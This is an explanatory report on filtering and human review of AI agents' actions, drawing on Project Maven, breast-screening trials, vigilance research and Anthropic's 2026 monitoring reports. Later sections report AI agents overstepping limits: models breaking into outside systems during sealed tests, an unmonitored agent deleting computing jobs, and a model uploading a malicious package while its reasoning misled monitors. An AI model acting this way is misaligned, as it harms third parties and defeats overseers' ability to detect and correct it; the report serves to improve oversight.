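| 10 items | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 items | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 items | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending everything to the reviewer was less safe than sending about two-thirds of it. These results come from a simulation in which Turan assumed how reviewers tire instead of measuring it in people. Turan acknowledges this and proposes a study with human reviewers. The simulation also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes when fresh, which is not true of real reviewers.

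The 64% and 72% figures do not generalise to other organisations because they come from a set in which most actions were dangerous. In the invented example, reviewing 64% of actions would mean reviewing 640,000 a day.

The result also depends on the order of review. In the simulation, the chance of missing a dangerous action depends only on how many items the reviewer has already seen, so harmless items reviewed before a dangerous one make a miss more likely. If the reviewer always took the riskiest items first, low-scoring items at the end could not affect earlier decisions, and reviewing everything would be at least as safe as reviewing part of it. Reviewers who check finished work can sort the whole list this way. When agents stop and wait for approval, reviewers can sort only the requests already waiting, so the filter's threshold matters more.

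### How accurate Maven has been

The first analysts to use Maven, in Somalia in 2017, soon gave up on it. Manson told Hendrix that the software judged each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and that it picked out far too many objects. The analysts disconnected it, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. They started using it again after Maven sent someone who understood their work to help adjust it. One question was whether to mark an object with a box or with a solid blob, which might cover a weapon on someone's shoulder.

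More than half of Maven's detections were still wrong, but during a live raid the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed.

The filter in the example has a precision of 0.9%, so just under 50% would be remarkably good for it. One likely reason the analysts had so little patience is that the labels appeared on top of video they were already watching, so each false alarm got in the way. A reviewer working through a list can dismiss a false alarm and move on. The precision people need therefore depends partly on how they receive the flags.

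The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) repeats these figures.

A commander would need to know how many of the filter's errors were misses and how many were false alarms. A single accuracy figure does not show this, so nobody can use it to work out what a different threshold would have done. Accuracy can also mislead when the base rate is low. In the example, a filter that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99% of actions but would catch no harmful ones.

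Performance also varied by location. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan did so only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. In Ukraine the models had trouble with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived there. At that rate, an image covering ten kilometres by ten would contain 1,000 false alarms.

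A filter threshold that works well on one kind of material may fail on another. An organisation that tests its filter on coding agents should therefore test it again before using it on agents that make payments.

A filter's confidence scores may not show that it is often wrong. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but rated its confidence at 90%, Air Force Times reported. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, said the cause was training on the wrong data. If an organisation had set its threshold by treating a score of 90 as a 90% chance of being right, about three-quarters of the items it trusted most would have been wrong.

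More recent official statements have mostly concerned speed. In a May 2025 speech, Vice Admiral Whitworth of the NGA said the models' processing delay had improved by 80% in a year (*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, 2025). He called it vital to distinguish combatants from non-combatants, but said the best measure of a year's progress was how quickly the models reached a conclusion. The agency had also accredited two AI models under a new scheme meant to ensure their reliability. CSIS wrote in 2026 that the Maven Smart System's performance had improved dramatically since 2024, but gave no new accuracy rate. The 2024 figures may therefore be well out of date, and outsiders cannot tell by how much.

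### A vehicle that people had missed

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance aircraft and sensors were focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version of Shabibi's Intercept article published by the monitoring group Airwars, describes what happened to the people inside the vehicle.

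One of them, Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

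The detection was a success in that the software found a vehicle people had missed. If Barakat's account is right, however, the vehicle posed no threat, and anyone counting threats would record a false alarm. The same detection can raise or lower a filter's precision depending on what the organisation counts as a correct flag.

The published accounts do not show whether or how anyone checked the vehicle between the detection and the attack. Without the flag, the commander might never have known the vehicle was there. A filter that detects more than people do also gives them more chances to make a wrong decision, so each new item needs a proper check.

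With most agent filters, a reviewer who wrongly blocks a harmless action usually delays some work, while a commander who wrongly accepts a detection may kill someone. An organisation overseeing agents can therefore usually tolerate far more false alarms than a military targeting team can, provided its reviewers can keep up with them.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Airwars had been recording alleged US strikes there since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results.

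| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 or so came from a higher average number of deaths per strike. That part of the comparison is less certain, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine strikes, so a few more or fewer would noticeably change the rate.

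Other changes at about the same time could each have increased both the number of strikes and the share that harmed civilians. Shortly before Maven's arrival, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration relaxed earlier rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

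To separate Maven's effect from that of other factors, researchers would need to compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, and may not know. In March 2026 a spokesperson said that the US military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

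The Somalia figures therefore do not show that Maven caused more civilian deaths, nor do they support the claim that it reduced them. Bot Mutiny notes that Shabibi's article contains no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

Some evidence suggests that such software could protect civilians. *Point, click, destroy* describes an incident in which US forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see the man. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it found him in less than a second. Kraus also reports that a Maven team member thinks earlier use of AI on drone video would have saved the ten civilians whom a US strike killed during the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021. That claim is speculation,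 and the shepherd is a single case, with no count of the people Maven overlooked in other videos.

Still, the shepherd was a reason to hold fire, while the vehicle at Barisha became a reason to attack. How much a filter improves safety depends partly on whether its users also have it look for evidence against acting. A filter for AI agents could do this by showing the reviewer the user's original request, which may reveal, for example, that the user never asked for a deletion the agent is about to make.

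### Rules, scores and layers

The simplest filter is a fixed rule, such as one that flags every payment above £500. Rules are cheap to run and predictable, and reviewers can easily see why an item reached them. But a rule that checks only the wording of a command will flag the harmless deletion of replaceable packages in Turan's set. It may also miss the encoded deletion command, which does not contain the words the rule searches for.

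A risk score from a trained model can use more context, including what the user asked for and what the agent did earlier. The organisation can also rank items by score and adjust the threshold as its reviewers' workload changes. But it has to keep testing the model, since the scores may become unreliable when the work changes, as Maven's did in the Philippines.

Many organisations could use both rules and a language model. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends sending each kind of detection to the simplest mechanism that can check it. Rules might block a few actions and allow others that cannot do harm. A language model would score the rest, and people would see only those with high scores. Jarmak adds that each layer must pass on the evidence the next one needs, because a reviewer who receives only a score of 83 has to start the investigation again.

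How much a second filter helps depends on how the organisation combines it with the first and whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose the second filter, like the first, catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flag an action if either filter does, with unrelated errors | 99 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
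| Flag an action only if both filters do, with unrelated errors | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Either arrangement, with identical errors | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Sending reviewers every action that either filter flags reduces misses but nearly doubles their work. Requiring both filters to flag an action leaves only 181 items, which one person could review in about six hours at two minutes each. Reviewers working at that pace are assumed to catch 90% of the harmful actions they see, so they would stop 73, ten more than with the stricter single filter.

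Real filters are unlikely to reach this best case because some harmless actions would trigger almost any filter. If the second filter repeated a tenth of the first one's false alarms, about 1,000 would remain and precision would fall from 45% to 7.5%. If the two filters made identical errors, adding the second would not change the results.

Filters tend to miss the same things when they are trained on the same data or depend on the same input. Two image-recognition models trained on footage of dusty ground may both fail in a jungle. Radar is a more useful second check on a camera in cloudy weather, because it may detect objects that clouds hide from the camera. A language model that looks for patterns in Maven's detections cannot report a vehicle that the image-recognition model failed to detect.

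Two agent filters may have the same weakness if both run on one language model, or if both read only the agent's own description of its work. A check on which files the agent actually changed would be more independent, since it would still work when the description was wrong. But some harmful actions may get past every filter the organisation has, and reviewers can find those only by checking some of the actions that no filter flagged.

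## Checking what the filter left out

The filter in the example misses ten harmful actions a day, but the organisation cannot learn this from its reviewers' work. Reviewers see only flagged items, so their records show how many flags were correct but contain nothing about the harmful actions the filter missed. If the filter missed 1,000 harmful actions a day instead of ten, its catch rate would be 8% instead of 90%, yet the reviewers would see the same 10,089 items and make the same decisions.

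To estimate how many items the filter missed, people have to review some of the items it didn't flag, called an *audit sample*. They should choose the sample at random, because a reviewer who picks whatever looks suspicious will tend to pick the kinds of action the filter already catches.

### What a random sample can show

If a share p of the unflagged items is harmful and people check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one harmful item is

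1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that a single item is harmless, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n items are. In the example, p is 10 in 989,911, or about 0.001%. A sample of 1,000 a day therefore has a 1% chance of including a harmful action, and the organisation would find one about every 99 days. At two minutes an item, checking the sample would take 33 hours a day, more than half of the ten reviewers' time.

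On most days the sample will contain no harmful actions. The *rule of three* then gives a quick upper limit on the share of unflagged actions that are harmful, which is probably below 3 ÷ n for a sample of n. If the true share is p, the chance of finding no harmful actions in the sample is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3 ÷ n when n is large. For a sample of 1,000 the limit is 0.3%, so a clean sample shows only that there were probably fewer than about 3,000 harmful actions among a million unflagged ones.

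Clean days add up, though slowly.

| Days without a find | Items checked | Upper limit on missed harmful actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,970 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 297 |
| 30 | 30,000 | 99 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 30 |
| 300 | 300,000 | 10 |

Combining samples from different days is valid only if the agents and the filter stay the same. If the organisation switches to a new model after two months, the earlier samples provide little evidence about the new one.

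A find can mislead as well. One harmful action in a day's sample of 1,000 would suggest that the filter missed 990 that day, 99 times the true number. A single find is consistent with anywhere from about 25 to 5,500 missed actions. The find is more useful as an example of what the filter misses. If it is a script that deletes files under an unusual command name, the organisation can search its logs for others like it.

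These figures assume that reviewers never make a mistake. If they notice only 90% of the harmful actions in the sample, they find one every 110 days instead of every 99, and the limit for one clean day rises to about 3,300. An organisation can measure how much reviewers miss by placing known bad items, called seeded errors, in the stream. It can also recheck flagged items that reviewers cleared. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that people at the company had dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, which left those tasks in use for longer.

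### Sampling where a miss would do most harm

Suppose eight of the ten missed actions are among the 5% of unflagged actions with the most serious consequences. This group includes large payments, permanent deletions and messages to outsiders, and contains about 49,500 actions a day. If reviewers use all 1,000 checks on this group, they find a harmful action about every six days.

The organisation should define this group by what an action can do, for example by which tool the agent used. If it used the filter's risk score instead, the group would probably leave out actions that the filter badly misjudged.

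Checking only the gravest 5% leaves the other 95% unexamined, so the organisation might split its sample, with 800 checks in the grave group and 200 elsewhere. To estimate the total, it weights each find by the number of actions that the checked item represents:

estimated harmful actions = finds × (actions in the group ÷ actions checked in the group), added up over the groups

Over 100 days, the results would typically look like this.

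| | Gravest 5% | Other 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged actions a day | 49,496 | 940,415 |
| Actions checked a day | 800 | 200 |
| Actions that each check represents | 62 | 4,702 |
| Harmful actions missed a day | 8 | 2 |
| Finds in 100 days | 13 | 0 |
| Estimated misses a day | 8 | 0 |

Without the weights, 13 finds in 100,000 checks would suggest 129 misses a day, because most of the checks were made where harmful actions are common. The weighted estimate of eight is close to the true figure of ten, but the larger group's share of it is very uncertain. By the rule of three, 20,000 clean checks in that group are consistent with up to 141 misses a day there, and a single find would add 47 a day to the estimate. This uncertainty may be acceptable if misses in that group do little damage, but the organisation should keep some checks there in case it has misjudged which actions are grave.

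Social media companies use a related method to estimate how much prohibited material gets past their filters. Facebook and YouTube have people label a random sample of views, rather than posts, and publish the share of views that showed something prohibited. A video seen a million times is then a million times as likely to enter the sample as one seen once, so the estimate reflects how much prohibited material people saw. An organisation whose agents make payments could sample by value in the same way, which would make a £10,000 payment 1,000 times as likely to be checked as a £10 one.

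### Footage that nobody watched

The US Army had a large store of unwatched drone video and could only guess what was in it. Wilson and Patel (2015) write in *Cognitive Load Assessment for Intelligence Analysts through FMV (FMV) Analytics* that analysts could search the recordings by place or time, but then had to watch everything the search returned. Most of the video was left untouched, and they write that "many targets of interest are assumed missed".

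Live missions also left analysts less time to search the recordings after an event. If a bomb went off on a road, an analyst could call up earlier video of that road and look for whoever had planted it. But this helps only when something has already drawn attention to the place, and someone still has to watch hours of video.

The Army was developing software that would label the contents of recorded video so that analysts could search it for objects such as vehicles. In a 2014 evaluation at Fort Huachuca in Arizona, analysts had ten minutes to find a specified target in each of several collections of video. The testers knew where the targets were, so they could count how many each analyst missed. This method is useful for comparing search tools, but it doesn't estimate how many targets remain in the Army's real archive.

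The first tool they tested rated the video's image quality from 1 to 14 and let analysts leave out the poorer clips. That saves time, but an analyst who leaves those clips out will miss any target that appears only in them.

The Army could have replaced its assumption with an estimate by auditing a modest sample of the unwatched footage. If analysts had reviewed 300 randomly chosen hours and found nothing important, the rule of three would imply that important events probably appeared in fewer than 1% of the unwatched hours. Five analysts watching six hours each per day could have finished the review in ten days.

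It is unclear whether any armed force has published such an audit. A force that carried one out would have good reason to keep it secret, since an enemy could learn from the results how much the force's surveillance misses.

### How breast screening counts its misses

Breast screening offers better evidence, because a cancer that screening misses usually becomes apparent later. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). The MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms needed a second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to normal screening or screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022.

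The software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. Those that scored 10, about 7% of the total, went to two radiologists, and nearly all the others went to one. The radiologists could see the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier mammograms, but radiologists were supposed to look at the images before turning the marks on.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
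|---|---|---|
| Women included in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. The last row of the table, from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, took much longer to obtain. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

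Calculating a catch rate requires these later diagnoses as well as the screening records. Screening found 338 of the 420 known cancers (80.5%) in the AI group and 262 of 355 (73.8%) in the other group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that this difference was statistically significant.

The fall in interval cancers from 93 to 82 could be due to chance, since the ratio between the two rates was 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand that the AI arrangement would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than normal, and the interval's upper end of 1.18 is just below that limit of 1.20. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the lighter workload did not lead to many more interval cancers, but not that it reduced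 their number.

Interval cancers are also an imperfect count of misses, since some tumours grow quickly after a screening at which there was nothing to see. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed the original mammograms for 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme and found visible signs of cancer in only 37. Random assignment largely deals with this problem, because fast-growing tumours should be about equally common in both groups.

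Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI supports using a filter to give low-scoring items less scrutiny, but it did not test giving them none, because at least one radiologist still read each mammogram. The marks on the images may also account for some of the extra cancers found. If so, sorting by risk alone would have produced a smaller gain.

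An organisation running AI agents could copy the design by randomly assigning tasks to two review arrangements and counting the harm discovered later. The count would include a deleted folder that someone eventually needed, but it would miss a customer list that an agent sent to a stranger without anyone noticing. The method could also be slow. MASAI's main result appeared in January 2026, three years after the last women were screened, and an organisation might replace its agents and its filter several times in that time.

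### Searching old logs after an incident

Agent logs are much easier to search than drone video because they are text, which another AI model can read. In July 2026 Anthropic looked for cases where its Claude models had reached the real internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which models had broken into other organisations' systems.

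Anthropic had used an AI agent to find transcripts to scan, specifically those in which Claude might have had internet access, but the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff discovered the set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. A more accurate scan would not have found this incident because its transcript was never scanned.

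Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

Finding the four known incidents again is some evidence that the search worked, but not very strong. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The search's designers also knew what those incidents looked like, and an undiscovered one might look different.

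Random sampling would not have settled the matter either. If reviewers checked 30,000 of the 472 million transcripts that the first pass set aside and found nothing, up to about 47,000 serious cases could remain. A broad search is much more likely to find another incident this rare, while a random sample is better for estimating how common a more frequent problem is.

Neither method works without records. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting turned off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for about 133 million exchanges between its models and outside contractors. The setting also stopped the company from recording what the filters would have flagged, so it could look for misuse only by going back to the raw transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had kept transcripts and ran a newer model over them.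 Apart from deliberate tests, the model flagged 62 exchanges, in which the company found no evidence of concerning misuse, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's report.

In another case that ai.rud.is describes, an agent working outside Anthropic's monitoring deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

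### How Anthropic samples its agents' logs

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic generally checked its models' test runs by having software review a sample of transcripts afterwards. According to ai.rud.is's summary, Anthropic's August report gave the following monitoring rates for other internal use.

| Internal traffic | Share that an AI monitor reads |
|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | All |
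| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding-agent software | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A further stage removes false alarms, and about 50 transcripts a week reach human reviewers.

Checking high-impact tool calls at a much higher rate than ordinary traffic follows the same reasoning as sampling the most serious 5% of actions in the example. But it is hard to know in advance where the harm will be. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all occurred in the kind of traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents, so these rates may be out of date.

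What a 0.2% sampling rate can catch depends on the unit sampled. A monitor that reads one whole transcript in 500 will probably miss any given incident. If it reads one call in 500 instead, there is a 63% chance that it reads at least one call from an agent that makes 500. But that call might be a step that looks harmless on its own, such as opening a web page, and is recognizable as part of an attack only when read with the others.

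These are also not audit samples in the sense used here, because people see only what the monitors flag. In an audit, someone would read transcripts that the monitors had passed as harmless. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, identifies a similar gap in what companies publish. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial transcripts of attacks, but not how many of them get through the later stages to a person. If a monitor flagged 90% of the transcripts and the next stage kept 80% of those, people would see only 72% of the total.

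OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently reported. GovAI notes that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. It recommends that companies publish the share of output they monitor for each kind of use, and the share of artificial attacks that reach human review.

### What summaries may hide

Reading raw logs is slow, so an organisation may want people to read summaries instead. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes such a system, which Anthropic began using in October 2024 when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by clicking and typing.

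The system works in two layers. A language model first summarizes each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments), in a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user wanted and what happened as a result. The model then combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report on that user's activity. The report points to representative interactions and includes a rating of potential harm, which determines whether a person should look at the report.

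Summarizing many interactions together can reveal harm that no single interaction shows. One request to click a button may be part of a website test, but thousands may come from a click farm, which cheats advertisers by faking interest in their ads. The summaries also revealed problems the instructions had not listed, including attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

Anthropic staff compared a selection of the first-layer summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether the interaction was harmful, and 98% complete enough. These are good results, but they are averages, and harmful interactions are rare. If summaries of the 1,000,000 actions in the example were equally complete, 20,000 would leave out something important, and these could include the summaries of all 100 harmful actions without changing the average.

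The second layer was harder to evaluate because its reports contain broader inferences about what a user is doing. A reviewer first read the report and, if they agreed that it pointed to possible misuse, read the interactions it cited and a random sample of the user's other interactions. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable in practice, but this procedure mainly tests whether worrying reports are correct. If a report wrongly made a user look harmless, the reviewer would have no reason to open the raw logs.

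This second layer could easily leave out a single harmful act. Suppose an agent completes 300 ordinary tasks for a user and in one of them copies a password file to an outside server. The summary of that task may mention the copying, but a report on all 300 could reasonably describe them as routine office work and cite typical examples. Grouping by user has a similar weakness, because if someone spreads an attack over 20 accounts, the report on each account may look unremarkable.

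Summaries may also repeat an agent's mistaken account of its actions. In one of the 2026 incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read models' reasoning. The monitors caught the other main incidents but would have missed this one, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A summary based on the same reasoning might describe the upload as part of an exercise. As with filters, a separate record of the address contacted and the file uploaded would guard against this.

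An organisation could test its summaries by having people read the raw logs of a random sample of users whose reports looked harmless. Sumers and colleagues object that having people read unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns and is impractical at the scale of modern AI services. A small sample would avoid most of the work but not the privacy problem, though that is likely to be less serious when the logs come from an organisation's own agents. The reviewers would go weeks or months without finding anything harmful, and would have to read as carefully throughout as they did at the start.

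## Keeping reviewers able to notice errors

Someone who has read harmless logs for weeks may look straight at a harmful action and not notice it. Attention tends to fade during a long watch. Even when alert, people miss rare things more often than common ones. When a machine has already given an answer, people also tend to accept it without enough checking, which psychologists call *automation bias*. A break may restore attention, but harmful actions will still be rare and reviewers will still tend to accept the machine's answer.

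### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed signals late in their watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test in which a pointer moved around a blank clock face one step a second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and the volunteer had to press a key. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported that volunteers missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three, so most of the decline happened within the first hour.

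Later laboratory studies often found a decline after only 15 to 20 minutes. European rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) suggests that this limit probably comes from that research. To test whether the limit suits the job, Buser and colleagues had 71 professional screeners inspect X-ray images for an hour, some with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and some without. Neither group became worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, but those who worked without breaks reported more distress.

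The researchers then ran a four-month trial at an airport, where 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time and stop earlier if they felt tired. On average they stopped after 35 minutes. Over about 250,000 images, their detection rate fell with time only when they were working through images quickly. Similarly, an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez found that detection fell by two percentage points over sessions of up to 30 minutes, but only among screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute.

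Screeners in the trial also decided faster as a session went on and sent fewer bags for a hand search. Buser takes this as a sign that they became less willing to call a bag suspicious, rather than less able to see what was in it. The trial does not show what would happen if an employer made everyone work the full hour, since tired screeners could leave early.

The results may differ from Mackworth's partly because a jump of the pointer lasts an instant, while an X-ray image stays on the screen until the screener decides. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between watching for brief signals and reading medical scans. Live drone video is more like Mackworth's clock, since an analyst who is typing in a chat room may never see a man who takes five seconds to cross a road. A record of an agent's actions is more like the X-ray, because the reviewer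 can read it again. Agent reviewers may therefore keep up their performance for longer than drone analysts, provided nobody rushes them.

Analysts in the Air Force's PED crews also work under conditions that a one-hour experiment cannot reproduce. Some have worked 12-hour shifts, day or night. Prince, Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,091 intelligence personnel in these crews for *Reassessment of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder in United States Air Force Distributed Common Ground System Operators* (2015). About 14% reported high psychological distress, twice the rate among support staff in the same wing, and 2% to 2.5% reported high levels of post-traumatic stress symptoms. The main sources of stress included heavy workloads, too few staff and shift work.

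Only 31% of the people invited answered the survey, and those under the most strain may have been more or less likely to reply. The survey measured distress rather than missed targets, so it cannot show how much tired analysts overlook. It does show that the shortage of analysts affected the analysts themselves as well as the amount of video they could cover.

### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search for targets in crowded pictures somewhat like those baggage screeners see. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

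Reviewers using the looser filter setting in the invented example would face almost the same odds, because only 0.9% of their flagged items are harmful. Particular kinds of harm would be rarer still. If five of the 90 harmful actions flagged each day involved stolen passwords, they would make up 0.05% of the reviewers' list. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a mobile game in which players screen luggage. Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

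In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many misses of rare targets were slips of the finger. People who have answered "no" hundreds of times may press the same key again just as they notice a target. Twenty volunteers searched pictures for tools such as hammers and drills, and half of the volunteers could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

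| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed without a correction key | Missed with a correction key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With the correction key, misses no longer rose significantly as tools became rarer. But the explanation did not hold for every kind of search. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used more realistic baggage images and found that people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. An undo button is still worth having, and an organisation can easily provide one by holding each approved action for a few seconds before the agent carries it out.

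The larger problem seems to be how much evidence people want before reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. A reviewer may therefore notice an odd file transfer but decide it is probably fine because the last 100 odd transfers were.

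Experience does not seem to protect people. The same analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. Some laboratory conditions may exaggerate the effect. It was larger in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right, perhaps because they were repeatedly told that nothing was there. Reviewers of AI agents rarely get such quick feedback, but Fleck and Mitroff gave none, and their volunteers still missed tools three times as often when tools were rare. Small studies also tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, and few experiments have tested targets rarer than 1%.

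The earlier comparison of the two filter settings assumed that reviewers at the stricter one, where 6.5% of flagged items are harmful, would catch 90% of the harmful items. If they missed 19%, as the volunteers without a correction key did when 10% of pictures had a tool, they would stop 57 of the 70 harmful actions flagged, not 63. If reviewers at the looser setting missed 31%, they would stop 62 of the 90. The effect of rarity on miss rates therefore does not by itself favour the stricter setting, and the case for that setting depends on the extra time reviewers would have for each item.

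The problem lies largely in the reviewer's threshold for stopping an action. An organisation can try to lower that threshold by telling reviewers to hold any action they cannot explain, though they would then stop more harmless actions too. Making reviewers take longer is less promising. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed to remove the effect in earlier experiments, including a forced delay before answering and a display of the areas the searcher had not yet looked at.

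### When the machine has already answered

Automation bias can lead people to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or to follow the machine's advice when other evidence shows that it is wrong. In both cases, the machine's answer replaces a search they would otherwise have made themselves.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer, saw a suggestion that supposedly came from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Participants were also more influenced by an adviser described as highly competent.

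This suggests that a short introduction to AI might make reviewers more trusting without making them better judges. But the participants were members of the public with no career or lives at stake, and trained analysts might behave differently.

Radiologists offer a closer comparison. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, both inexperienced and very experienced readers chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for inexperienced readers and 46% for very experienced ones.

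The filter in the example creates a different problem. More than 99% of its flags are false at the looser setting, so reviewers will soon learn to ignore them. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) gives a similar warning about intelligence analysts, who might disregard two useful connections if software listed them among 100 spurious ones.

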